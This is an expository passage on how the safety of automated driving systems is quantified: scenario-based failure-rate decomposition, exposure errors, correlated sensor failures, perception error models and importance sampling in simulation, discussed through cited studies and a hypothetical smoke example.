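A more promising method measures a frequent event that comes before the failure. Emergency braking acts on predicted collisions, so a false braking event needs a false prediction first:

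rate of false braking = rate of false predictions × P(braking given a false prediction).

If only one false prediction in 1,000 leads to braking, false predictions are 1,000 times as frequent as the failure, and a short drive can estimate their rate. Engineers still need data to estimate the fraction that lead to braking. They could use recordings made with an older car, but they would have to show that both cars make the same kinds of false prediction, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to adjust for a difference.

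Redundant sensors could reduce the required testing even more, but only if they fail independently. If two independent sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Demonstrating each sensor's rate separately takes about 3,000 obstacles without a miss, whereas demonstrating the combined rate directly takes about 3 million. However, distance or fog can cause both sensors to miss the same obstacle, in which case their failures are not independent.

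Sequential tests check the results as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. They let a company continue after a failure instead of starting again, but they don't greatly reduce the miles needed when there are no failures. At 99 per cent confidence, the standard version can finish sooner than a failure-free drive only if it would wrongly reject about 92 per cent of systems that meet its target.

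Companies could also send test cars along routes with more difficult situations and then correct for how often those situations occur. Betschinske and colleagues found no work that had justified a shorter test drive this way. A route involves so many factors that the correction is hard to calculate, and failures may be more common on a road without the road causing them. Companies can safely leave out roads only if the system never operates on them.

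Developers can test a software update by replaying recorded drives through it instead of driving again. This works less well when the sensors change, because a new camera in a different position would have recorded different images. In 2021 a supplier announced a system that converts old recordings for new sensors, but the supplier has not published enough detail for anyone to check the claim.

The review also covers Bayesian estimates that use prior evidence, extrapolation from near misses, and scenario-based tests. It concludes that none of the ten methods is both broadly accepted and fully worked out, and that none can fully replace road driving. Scenario-based tests, which Betschinske and colleagues expect to shape future practice, still need road recordings to show which scenarios occur and whether any are missing from the test collection.

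## Building the rate from scenario classes and perception errors

Scenario-based assessment replaces one very long drive with many smaller measurements. For each scenario class, such as a car that cuts in, engineers estimate the exposure, meaning how often it occurs, and the probability that the vehicle fails when it does. They multiply the two and add up the results:

λ = e₁·θ₁ + e₂·θ₂ + … + eₙ·θₙ.

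Here eⱼ is the number of times class j occurs per mile or per hour, and θⱼ is the failure probability per occurrence.

This method requires less driving because it measures how often a condition occurs separately from how often the vehicle fails in it. For the hypothetical vehicle, fire records and roadside cameras could show how often smoke crosses unlit roads, without an automated car. A hundred runs through staged smoke would then give the failure probability to within about ten percentage points. Random driving would take about 100 million miles to encounter smoke that many times. However, the engineers have to assume that staged smoke resembles real smoke, that the records fit the vehicle's routes, and that the list of scenario classes leaves out nothing important.

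### Limits for single classes

According to *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), an assessor needs the exposure of each functional scenario (a scenario class described in words), the probability of each concrete scenario within it, and a tolerable rate for each level of severity. The paper takes the exposures and probabilities as given, so the quality of the result depends on the data behind them.

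The tolerable rate applies to each functional scenario separately. If a vehicle just meets a limit of one serious injury per 100 million hours in each of 500 functional scenarios, its total rate is one per 200,000 hours. Splitting a scenario in two also lowers the rate in each part, so a vehicle can pass simply because the catalogue is finer. Adding up the rates across all scenarios avoids both problems.

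Exposure also determines how well the vehicle has to perform. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima limit the probability of hazardous behaviour within a group of crash-relevant scenarios, taking the group's exposure into account. Suppose the invented vehicle's engineers can tolerate 10⁻⁸ smoke-related failures per mile. If they estimate that one mile in a million is smoky, the vehicle may fail in 1 per cent of smoky miles. If smoke is actually ten times as common, the requirement should have been 0.1 per cent, and a vehicle that only just meets the 1 per cent requirement will fail in smoke at ten times the tolerable rate.

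### De Gelder's risk calculation

*Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) applies the decomposition to driving data, with a case study of a controller for the car's speed in three types of scenario. According to Putze and colleagues, the method multiplies the expected exposure, severity and controllability (how well the people involved can still avoid the harm) of each scenario class. The exposure comes from recordings of experienced drivers on a prescribed route, and the severity and controllability come from simulations.

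A prescribed route makes the recordings easy to compare, but the resulting exposures describe only that route. Putze and colleagues point out that De Gelder and colleagues also built two triggering conditions into their simulations without considering how often each occurs. Such a simulation shows how the controller performs once the condition is present. For the invented vehicle, it would give the failure probability of one half in smoke, but not the share of miles with smoke, one in a million, which is needed to calculate the failure rate.

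### A partly blocked lane

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) follow one scenario class from fleet data to injuries per hour. They describe the framework behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The authors gave up some realism in the numbers to keep the examples clear, so the figures illustrate the calculation but don't measure the car's safety.

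In the example, a stationary vehicle from a congested neighbouring lane sticks out into the car's lane. This happens 0.02 times per hour, or once every 50 hours. Data from customers' cars show how the car's speed and the other vehicle's angle and position vary between encounters. In these data, 72 per cent of the intruding vehicles are cars and 28 per cent are trucks. Werling and colleagues fit a joint distribution to the data because some of the variables are related.

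Customers' cars carry older sensors, so the engineers can't use their data to measure how well the new ones work. They instead re-enact the scenario 1,000 times on a test track, with speeds and positions drawn from the fleet distribution. One of the three sensor channels never misses the obstacle, one misses it once and one misses it twice. When a sensor detects the obstacle, a regression model predicts the detection distance from the speed, angle and offset. In the sensor example, these factors explain about 48 per cent of the variance in distance, and the model treats the rest as random.

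The car brakes at 7 m/s² once two of the three channels report that the obstacle is too close. If it is travelling at speed v₀ and starts to brake at a distance d from the obstacle, it hits it at

v = √(v₀² − 2·7·d),

or stops in time if the value under the root is negative. At 16 metres per second, it needs about 18 metres to stop. If it has only 10, it hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second. Injury curves based on accident data convert the collision into a probability of injury, which also depends on the two vehicles' masses, since hitting a heavy truck slows the car more abruptly than hitting another car.

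Werling and colleagues simulate 100,000 encounters and find an average injury probability of 5.60 × 10⁻⁵, with a 95 per cent margin of 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. They count injuries at or above the second of three severity levels. Multiplying by the exposure gives

0.02 per hour × 5.60 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour.

The rate from this one scenario is roughly ten times the budget for the whole system. In the simulation, the risk depends mainly on the car's speed, and more accurate braking would hardly reduce it. The engineers therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

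The margin of 19 per cent covers only the simulation's randomness. If the exposure came from 20 sightings in 1,000 hours, its 95 per cent interval would run from 0.012 to 0.031 per hour. Even a perfect simulation with unlimited encounters would then leave the injury rate uncertain between 0.7 and 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

The result also depends on which factors the engineers include. Werling and colleagues compare two ways of choosing them, using artificial data from a known formula in which the angle of the intruding vehicle has no effect at low speed and a large one at high speed. Changing one factor at a time, in 100 runs, suggested that the angle did not matter, because this design varied the angle only at low speed. Testing all combinations took 96 runs and showed the angle's effect. A team that relied on the first design would have left the angle out of the model and missed the most dangerous combination.

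### Which weights matter

Moving a share δ of the miles from class a to class b changes the rate by

δ · (θ_b − θ_a).

An error in the weights therefore matters only if it moves miles between classes with very different failure probabilities.

| Error in the weights | Calculated failure rate per mile |
|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Smoke ten times as common | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Smoke a tenth as common | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
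| Weight of ordinary driving 10 per cent too low | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last row leaves a tenth of all miles unassigned. If the engineers assigned those miles to smoke, the calculated rate would jump to 0.05 per mile.

The more a class contributes to the total failure rate, the more accurately engineers need to measure its weight. Smoke contributes five sixths of the rate, so an error of 10 per cent in its weight changes the total by about 8 per cent. The same error in the weight of ordinary driving, which contributes the other sixth, changes the total by less than 2 per cent. Extra data is therefore often most useful when it covers a rare class. But engineers can only rank classes by their estimated contributions, so a class whose frequency they have badly underestimated will look unimportant.

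Intervals for the scenario weights and failure probabilities can be combined into an interval for the overall failure rate. Suppose ten million recorded miles include ten smoky ones, and the vehicle fails in five of them. The 95 per cent interval is 0.48 to 1.84 per million for the share of smoky miles, and 0.19 to 0.81 for the probability of failure in a smoky mile. If the rate in ordinary driving is treated as known, combining the two lower limits and then the two upper limits gives an overall failure rate between 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This combined interval has at least 90 per cent confidence, because each of the two original intervals has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value.

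A thousand runs through staged smoke would narrow the estimated failure probability to within about 0.03 of 0.5. The failure rate could still be anywhere from 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, because the estimate of how often smoke occurs would be based on only ten sightings on the road.

### Everything else

Nobody has a complete list of the situations a system will meet, as Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, also note. The calculation therefore needs an explicit class for everything else, with its own weight r and failure probability θᵣ:

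λ = Σ eⱼ·θⱼ + r·θᵣ.

Suppose the invented vehicle's listed classes, including smoke, cover all but one mile in 100,000. If the engineers know nothing about how the vehicle behaves in the remaining miles, θᵣ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the total rate anywhere from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.06 × 10⁻⁵. Those few remaining miles add far more uncertainty to the total rate than the ordinary miles do.

Analysts can accidentally hide this uncertainty by rescaling the listed weights to add up to 1. They are then assuming that the vehicle fails as rarely in unlisted conditions as in listed ones, which is a poor assumption because nobody has designed or tested the vehicle for unlisted conditions.

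Engineers can lower the upper limit by showing that either r or θᵣ is small. To keep the remainder below 10⁻⁷ per mile without any evidence about θᵣ, they would need about 30 million representative miles with no unlisted condition. If they show that the vehicle fails in no more than a tenth of unlisted situations, perhaps because it slows down when it doesn't recognise something, a remainder of one mile in 100,000 adds at most 10⁻⁶ per mile.

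### Coverage and rates

Test teams often report coverage, such as the share of listed scenario classes in which they have run a test. Coverage can show that the team has not forgotten a class it knows about. It can't be converted into a failure rate, because each class counts equally whether it occurs every minute or once a decade.

Suppose a team runs 100 tests in each of 1,000 classes, with no failures. If all the classes are equally common, the result is as strong as 100,000 random scenarios without a failure, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per scenario. If instead one class makes up half of all scenarios, only 100 tests cover that half. Those tests are consistent with a failure probability of 3 per cent in that class, so the bound on the overall rate rises to 1.5 per cent, even though coverage is 100 per cent in both cases.

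Adding classes may make the estimate worse. If a team spreads 100,000 tests evenly over 10,000 classes, each class gets only ten. Coverage looks more thorough, but the evidence about the common classes is weaker than it would be with fewer classes.

### Exposure and occurrence in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 distinguishes two frequencies, occurrence and exposure. Occurrence is the probability of meeting a triggering condition while the system is in use. Exposure refers to being in a scenario in which a hazard can lead to harm. In the example of ice on a truck's roof, occurrence is how often the car drives behind such a truck. Exposure accounts for the ice coming loose, since driving too close to the truck does no harm until then.

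Putze and colleagues found that the standard treats occurrence as part of the risk but never formally defines it. The standard also takes its definition of exposure from ISO 26262, which is about broken parts, so they propose a definition that fits a car in which nothing breaks. They also object that assessors begin the risk evaluation by asking only whether severity and controllability are zero. Because this leaves out exposure, a hazard that arises every day is treated the same as one that arises once in ten years.

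They also criticise ISO's sample calculation, which converts a tolerable rate of harm into a tolerable rate of false braking. The calculation considers only one hazardous behaviour, but several can lead to the same injury. For example, ice can hit the car because the car followed too closely, or because it began a badly planned swerve and had to abort it. The tolerable rate has to cover all these chains of events together. Each probability also has to be conditional on every earlier step, not just the preceding one. The chance that a rear-end collision is severe, for example, depends on how the car braked as well as on the following driver's failure to react.

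The most serious objection, from Putze and colleagues, is that exposure depends on the driving system, through its ODD and its choice of routes. ISO's example assumes that exposure is known from field data, as if it were a property of the road. A system that works only in traffic jams, or only behind another vehicle, will spend more time behind trucks. Suppose human drivers spend 5 per cent of their time behind a truck and the automated car spends 30 per cent. An analyst who uses the human figure will underestimate the risk from falling ice by a factor of six, even with a perfect estimate of how many trucks carry ice.

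This objection also applies to de Gelder and colleagues' recordings, because human drivers chose the speeds and gaps. The recordings are still useful for estimating conditions that hardly depend on who is driving, such as how often there is fog on a particular road, but the frequency of close cut-ins does depend on the driver. Putze and colleagues ask for a check on the actual system, or at least a reason to skip it, for every probability in the sum. This is a lot of work, but the alternative is to apply one driver's exposure to another without knowing the error.

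### From a missed frame to a collision

Engineers can also try to build the failure probability within a class from errors in perception. For a missed pedestrian to cause a collision, the miss has to last over several frames, the pedestrian has to be on the car's planned path, the car has to need to brake or steer, and nothing else may prevent the crash. In symbols,

collision rate = m · P(on path) · P(response needed) · P(collision),

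where m is the number of lasting misses per hour and each probability is conditional on everything before it. If a car has ten lasting misses an hour, and the probabilities are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, it has one collision in 100,000 hours.

When the numbers come from different tests, it is easy to overlook the condition on each probability. The calculation needs the share of objects requiring a sudden response among those on the car's path that the detector missed, but an engineer might measure the share among all objects on the path. These shares can differ because some objects that are hard to detect also require hard braking, such as a child who steps out between parked cars. If the share is one in 1,000 among all objects on the path but one in 50 among the missed ones, the collision rate is 20 times higher than the engineer calculated.

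Weather can likewise make perception errors coincide with problems elsewhere in the car. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose a tenth of approaches are wet, detection is late in 0.1 per cent of dry approaches and 1 per cent of wet ones, and grip is very poor in 0.1 per cent of dry approaches and 10 per cent of wet ones. Multiplying the overall rates of late detection and poor grip gives a joint probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Calculating the joint probability separately for dry and wet roads and taking the weighted average gives about 10⁻⁴, roughly five times as much, even if late detection and poor grip are independent within each kind of weather.

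### A bound that allows for lasting errors

The method in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) does not require knowing how long perception errors last. In its deliberately simple model, a car drives at constant speed along a straight, one-lane road on which stationary obstacles sometimes appear. The car brakes when its estimated distance to an obstacle falls below a threshold. Because this threshold is longer than the stopping distance, the car has several frames in which it can still brake in time, and it collides only if its estimate stays above the threshold in all of them.

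Because errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, multiplying the error probabilities of the frames would greatly understate the risk. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore use the cautious bound

P(collision) ≤ the smallest error probability of any single frame.

This holds however the errors cluster, because the frames cannot all be wrong at once more often than any one of them is wrong. Independent errors are assumed only to show that a car is unsafe. If a car would have too many collisions even with independent errors, it will probably have more in reality.

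Multiplying the bound on error probability by the frequency of obstacles gives a bound on the collision rate. If the car meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 kilometres and the probability of an error at each is below 0.001, the collision rate is below one per 100,000 kilometres. The two limits can come from separate data, and the chance that either is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong.

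The method appears to need only a modest amount of data. To show with 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below one collision per million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues set limits of one obstacle per 1,000 kilometres and one perception error per 1,000 samples. If the true values are half these limits, about 26,500 kilometres of observed road give the obstacle test an 80 per cent chance of success, and about 15,900 perception samples do the same for the error test. The chance that both succeed is about 64 per cent if the data are independent. A test drive would have to cover 2.3 million kilometres without a collision to give the same confidence.

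However, at one obstacle per 2,000 kilometres, a car would have to drive about 32 million kilometres to collect 15,900 perception samples. The saving therefore depends on staging obstacles or taking them from other sources, and their mix of shapes, colours and lighting has to match that of obstacles on real roads. A team that stages mostly cardboard boxes will not learn how often the detector misses a dark tyre at night.

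The team also can't select samples based on the detector's output. If they save a frame only when the system reports a nearby obstacle, the data will never include the obstacles it missed. Choosing frames at random within the braking zone avoids this bias. The example also treats false braking as harmless, so a detector that always reports an obstacle would pass.

### Errors that traffic hides

Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), at City, University of London and Intel, approach the same problem by modelling how often a perception error coincides with danger. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, they describe a car that switches at random between ordinary traffic and hazards. The car may recognise a hazard at once, late or not at all, and each case has its own probability of an accident.

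The hazards come from HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Popov and colleagues used traffic at 100 to 130 km/h and counted a hazard whenever two cars could collide within five seconds under cautious assumptions about how they might brake or accelerate. On average, a hazard lasted about four seconds and the next began 18 seconds after it ended. At that rate, there would be roughly 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving.

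If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, it will overlook about 150 in that time, but in the model the probability of an accident is almost 2 per cent. The car notices at least 99 per cent of overlooked hazards after a short delay, and late detection rarely leads to an accident in the model. Other perception errors occur in ordinary traffic and have no effect in the model. A perception system can therefore fail much more often than the car is allowed to crash.

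The estimated accident rate depends on how often a hazard that the car notices late ends in an accident. Popov and colleagues had to assume this figure, and their model puts it at about once in 10,000 cases. If the true figure were one in 100, the 150 overlooked hazards would cause about 1.5 accidents on average, and the probability of at least one would be close to 80 per cent. The recordings show how often hazards arise, but not what would happen if a car failed to react to them.

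Popov and colleagues call a 2 per cent accident probability modest safety, but it corresponds to about two accidents per million hours, well below the limit of ten that they set at the start of the paper, based on human drivers. The model is much more sensitive to wrong responses than to how long the car overlooks a hazard or how many false alarms occur, neither of which made a visible difference over the ranges tested. If the car perceives every hazard correctly but responds wrongly to one in a million, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours is more than 80 per cent, because there are so many hazards that even a very rare mistake will probably occur.

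The model assumes that an automated car meets hazards as often as human drivers do, an assumption that Putze and colleagues reject. By this definition, a car would have fewer hazards if it kept a longer gap and more if it braked unexpectedly. Popov and colleagues also acknowledge that the overlooked hazards may differ in kind from the others and may last longer.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to eight driving states, defined by whether the car is driving fast or slowly, whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, and whether it needs to brake. The frequencies of the 56 possible changes from one state to another come from recordings of human drivers. Seven of these changes never occurred in the recordings and four occurred at most four times, so even this coarse division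 leaves some weights with almost no data.

When perception errors were equally likely in every driving state, errors during fast driving between intersections caused the most serious accidents. An average error rate for the whole drive would hide this difference. In another comparison, perception failed on one hazard in 1,000, and the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours was 0.1 per cent. With perfect perception and the higher of two tested decision failure rates, the probability was 1.2 per cent. The paper calls this a gap of two orders of magnitude, but the figures differ by a factor of 12. The researchers chose both failure rates, so the comparison doesn't show that decisions are generally the weaker part of an automated car.

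They present the model mainly as a tool for early design, to divide the tolerable accident rate among the car's components. Once a fleet has driven enough to measure its accident rate precisely, feeding the same data into the model would give a wider interval than counting the accidents. The model can still help predict the rate in another country or in future traffic, where there are no accidents to count yet.

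### Sensors that fail together

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and the car fails only if both miss the same obstacle. If their misses are independent, the joint probability is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Now suppose one obstacle in a million appears in smoke that blinds both sensors. The joint probability is then at least 10⁻⁶, or 100 times as high.

Each sensor can still have the same overall miss rate of 10⁻⁴, because the smoke accounts for only 1 per cent of its misses. Testing the sensors separately therefore can't reveal the problem. The two separate rates are consistent with any joint probability from zero, if the sensors never miss the same obstacle, to 10⁻⁴, if they always miss the same ones.

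Werling and colleagues show how much work independence appears to save. In their example of three sensors that missed zero, one and two of 1,000 obstacles, they estimate each failure probability as

p = (failures + 1)/(trials + 2),

which is 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The added numbers come from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely, so a sensor without a failure still gets a rate above zero. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the obstacle, so it fails to brake if at least two miss it:

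p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the whole system without looking inside it would take about 90,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. But if one obstacle in 10,000 disables two of the sensors at once, the failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the calculated value. A test with 1,000 obstacles has a 90 per cent chance of including no such obstacle.

The full framework accounts for some dependence between sensor failures. Werling and colleagues give the example of radar and lidar, which may both struggle to tell a stationary object from its background. They estimate each sensor's performance separately for each scenario and include factors that affect several sensors, such as speed and the angle of the obstacle. If they know of a shared cause, they split the data by whether it is present. This works for causes that somebody has thought of and measured,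 but the framework otherwise still assumes that the failures are independent.

Engineers can also estimate the shared part directly. In the beta-factor model, which Werling and colleagues mention as an alternative, a fraction β of each component's failures also affects the others. For the camera and lidar, β is 1 per cent and the joint probability is roughly β × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. To show with 95 per cent confidence that β is no higher than 1 per cent, the team would need about 300 camera misses, none of them shared by the lidar. At one miss in 10,000, that takes three million obstacles. Demonstrating the joint rate of 10⁻⁶ directly takes the same number, so checking for shared failures by testing alone leaves no saving in the amount of testing.

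Physical reasoning can replace some of this testing. Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that lighting affects a camera's signal but should not affect a lidar's, and they expect the remaining noise in the two sensors to be at most weakly related once the weather and scene layout are fixed. Werling and colleagues suggest training the sensor channels on separate data, so they are less likely to learn the same mistakes. These arguments are strong for darkness, which doesn't affect a lidar, but weak for smoke, which blocks the light that both sensors use.

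## Sampling rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can drive the hypothetical vehicle through smoke as often as they want, without waiting for a fire. The simulated failure rate will then be too high, but they can correct it if they know how often smoke occurs on the road. In this method, called importance sampling, engineers test rare cases more often than they occur and weight each result by how common its conditions are on the road relative to the simulation.

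### How the weights work

Let p(i) be the probability of input i in operation and q(i) the probability with which the simulator produces it. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate by q(i) changes nothing:

λ = Σ p(i) · f(i) = Σ q(i) · [p(i)/q(i)] · f(i).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, in which each failure counts with the weight w(i) = p(i)/q(i). After N simulated miles, the estimate is

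(1/N) · (sum of w(i) over the miles that ended in failure).

The simulator must be able to produce every input on which the vehicle can fail in operation, because the sum leaves out any input with q(i) = 0, however dangerous.

Suppose half of 1,000 simulated miles are smoky. Smoke occurs on one mile in a million on the road, so each smoky mile has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The vehicle fails in about 250 of the 500 smoky miles, which gives

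250 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per mile.

This is smoke's actual contribution to the failure rate. If the team repeated the simulation many times, about 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between 4.5 and 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. Random driving would take about 670 million miles to reach the same precision.

The estimate leaves out the 10⁻⁷ that ordinary driving contributes to the failure rate, because 500 ordinary miles almost never include a failure. If one did occur, its weight of about 2 would add 0.002 to the estimate, more than 3,000 times the true rate. The engineers therefore need a separate estimate for ordinary driving, with a sampling distribution that makes its failures common too.

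Suppose smoke actually occurs on one mile in 100,000. The simulated miles are the same as before, with about 250 failures, and the engineers still use the weight 2 × 10⁻⁶. They therefore report 5 × 10⁻⁷ with the same narrow interval, but the true contribution is 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times as high. Simulating a million more miles would narrow the interval around the wrong value, because importance sampling reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in the assumed distribution.

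The engineers can at least reuse their runs. If they later learn the true share from fire records, they can replace the weight with 2 × 10⁻⁵ and get the right answer. If they can't settle on one share, they can repeat the calculation for a range of shares and report the worst result. New weights don't help with smoke denser than any they simulated.

### Finding a good sampling distribution

In this example, the engineers already know that smoke is the problem. A realistic simulation contains hundreds of random quantities, such as the acceleration of every nearby car at every moment, and nobody knows in advance which combinations end in a crash. The ideal sampling distribution would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability in operation:

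q*(i) = p(i) · 1[i causes a failure] ÷ λ.

Every run would then be a failure with weight λ, so a single run would give the exact rate. But constructing this distribution requires knowing λ, so adaptive methods are designed to approximate it in steps.

In the cross-entropy method, engineers simulate a batch of runs and rank them by how close they came to a crash, for example by the smallest gap between two cars. They keep the worst few per cent, adjust the sampling distribution to make such runs more common, and simulate the next batch. More likely runs count for more in the adjustment, which steers the search towards plausible crashes. After several rounds, many runs end in a crash, and the engineers estimate the failure rate from a final, weighted batch.

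Another approach, staged sampling, divides a small probability into larger ones:

P(crash) = P(gap below 10 m) × P(gap below 5 m, given below 10 m) × … × P(crash, given the last gap).

Each stage starts from the runs that passed the previous one. If six stages each have a probability of one in ten, the product is one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, or 6,000 in total, the standard error is about 23 per cent of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision.

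Both methods need a measure that changes gradually as a run gets closer to failure. The gap to the car ahead works well for late braking. It doesn't help when the car under test stops in good time for everything except a trailer lying on its side. All the other runs end with a comfortable gap, so ranking them by gap does not lead the search towards trailers.

### Adversarial traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended importance sampling to the behaviour of surrounding traffic. Most of the simulated drivers behave like drivers in recordings, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Training rewards the network for reducing the variance of the weighted estimate, which favours manoeuvres that are dangerous but still plausible. Most moments in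 traffic carry no information about crashes, so the researchers removed them from the training data. In one comparison they discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and a network trained on all the steps failed to learn.

In each test of the basic experiment, an automated car drove 400 metres on a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of tests in natural traffic, or about once in 1.6 million miles, and in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of tests in adversarial traffic. When weighted to correct for the difference in traffic, the adversarial tests gave the same crash rate as the natural ones. Estimating the rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million natural tests or 91,000 adversarial ones, about 2,100 times fewer.

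Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic. Without this check, they might have missed a problem with a simpler way of training the network. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate came out too low. They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on test tracks with virtual traffic around it.

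The paper calls the method "unbiased" because its expected result is the same as in the simulated natural traffic. This does not show that the simulated traffic matches real traffic. The simulation randomises only the manoeuvres of other vehicles, so the crash rate does not include failures caused by smoke, glare or an unfamiliar object.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes a similar check at a higher failure rate, using a simplified adaptive cruise control that must brake for the car ahead. Direct simulation with 100 million samples gave a failure probability of 0.00845. The weighted estimate approached this value quickly, while a bound based on direct sampling varied widely. But the paper assumes that all starting states within its chosen set are equally likely, which may not hold in real traffic. Direct simulation is also practical in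 this case, because about one test in 118 fails. Estimates for much rarer events can be checked too, at least outside driving. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compares its estimates for language models with independent reference values for events as rare as one in a billion.

### Models of perception error

Importance sampling can also make perception errors more common in simulation. Simulated camera images look different from real ones, so a detector may fail on different objects in a simulator than on the road. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) replaces simulated images with a perception error model, a small neural network that uses an obstacle's type, position, rotation and occlusion to predict how likely the real detector is to find it. At each time step, the simulator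 draws "detected" or "missed" from this model, and the car reacts accordingly.

The error model was trained on 37,498 obstacles in real images from the KITTI dataset. In the driving test, a car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, and has to brake when the car ahead stops abruptly. A gap of less than two metres counts as a crash.

| Sampling method | Crashes in final runs | Estimated crash probability |
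|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Naive, 100 runs | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Naive, 1,000 runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The naive sampling distribution caused the most crashes but gave by far the worst estimates. Its crashes came from very unlikely sequences of errors, so they had almost no weight. Its sample missed the likelier sequences, which account for nearly all the probability of a crash. The standard error did not reflect this problem. With 100 runs, it was only 18 per cent of the naive estimate, compared with 76 per cent of the adaptive estimate. The adaptive estimate is more credible, but it could also be too low if the search missed some likelier way to crash, and there is no independent value to check it against.

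A larger concern is that the error model treats misses at successive time steps as independent once it has accounted for the obstacle's position and other listed properties. Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate the difficulty of direct simulation with a detector that misses one image in 100 and has to miss 20 in a row to cause a crash. They calculate the probability of this as 10⁻⁴⁰. Misses that persist from frame to frame would make such a crash far more likely, but no sampling method can find them if the model leaves them out.

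Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections from the road, and that it can't produce false detections. Even on KITTI, the model separates misses from detections only moderately well. Given one obstacle that the detector found and one that it missed, the model assigns the higher detection probability to the one it found about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

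### Searches that find failures but give no rate

Some methods only look for failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies two of them to the planner of a commercial automated truck from Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's perception of the car's position.

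The first method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely errors that cause a collision. The second, diffusion-based failure sampling, generates sequences of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains on them. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 simulated episodes. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 episodes, and diffusion-based sampling in about 3 per cent.

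These percentages measure how well each search works, since the truck and its software were the same throughout. To calculate a failure rate, an analyst would have to divide each error sequence's probability under the noise model by its probability under the search. Warner and colleagues do not report such an estimate. The random test's 2,000 episodes without a collision imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a collision probability below about 0.15 per cent per cut-in under the assumed errors. The hundreds of collisions from the searches don't tighten this bound.

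Weights alone might not be enough for adaptive stress testing, because the collisions it finds tend to follow a single pattern. A weighted estimate would leave out other kinds of collision. Diffusion-based sampling found more varied and more likely collisions, but only nine. By the researchers' criterion, the truck could have avoided five of these by braking.

The sensor errors are also assumed rather than measured. For a car 50 metres ahead, the noise model uses a standard deviation of two metres in the direction of travel. Warner and colleagues treat this as an upper limit for any sensor that meets its specification, so a real truck should be at least as safe as the simulated one. However, the model draws a new error with an average of zero at each time step, so it hardly ever simulates a sensor that places a car two metres too far away for several seconds or misses it completely. The researchers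 also did not compare the simulator with real driving.

Searches are still useful for repairs. Zhao and colleagues show that a team removes a fault sooner by searching than by testing on random driving if each search test is more likely to trigger the fault. Suppose a team divides its tests equally among 1,000 scenario classes, and one class contains a fault. That class gets more tests than it would under random driving only if it makes up less than a thousandth of operation. Smoke is far rarer than that. If the fault were instead in a class that makes up half of all driving, the class would get one five-hundredth as many tests as under random driving.

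### Where the assumed distribution comes from

Each weight p(i)/q(i) depends on the assumed operating distribution. Road data can show how often a car cuts in, but a simulator also needs the probability of each specific way the cut-in can unfold. Engineers usually get these probabilities from recorded traffic, by fitting curves or training a model to imitate drivers.

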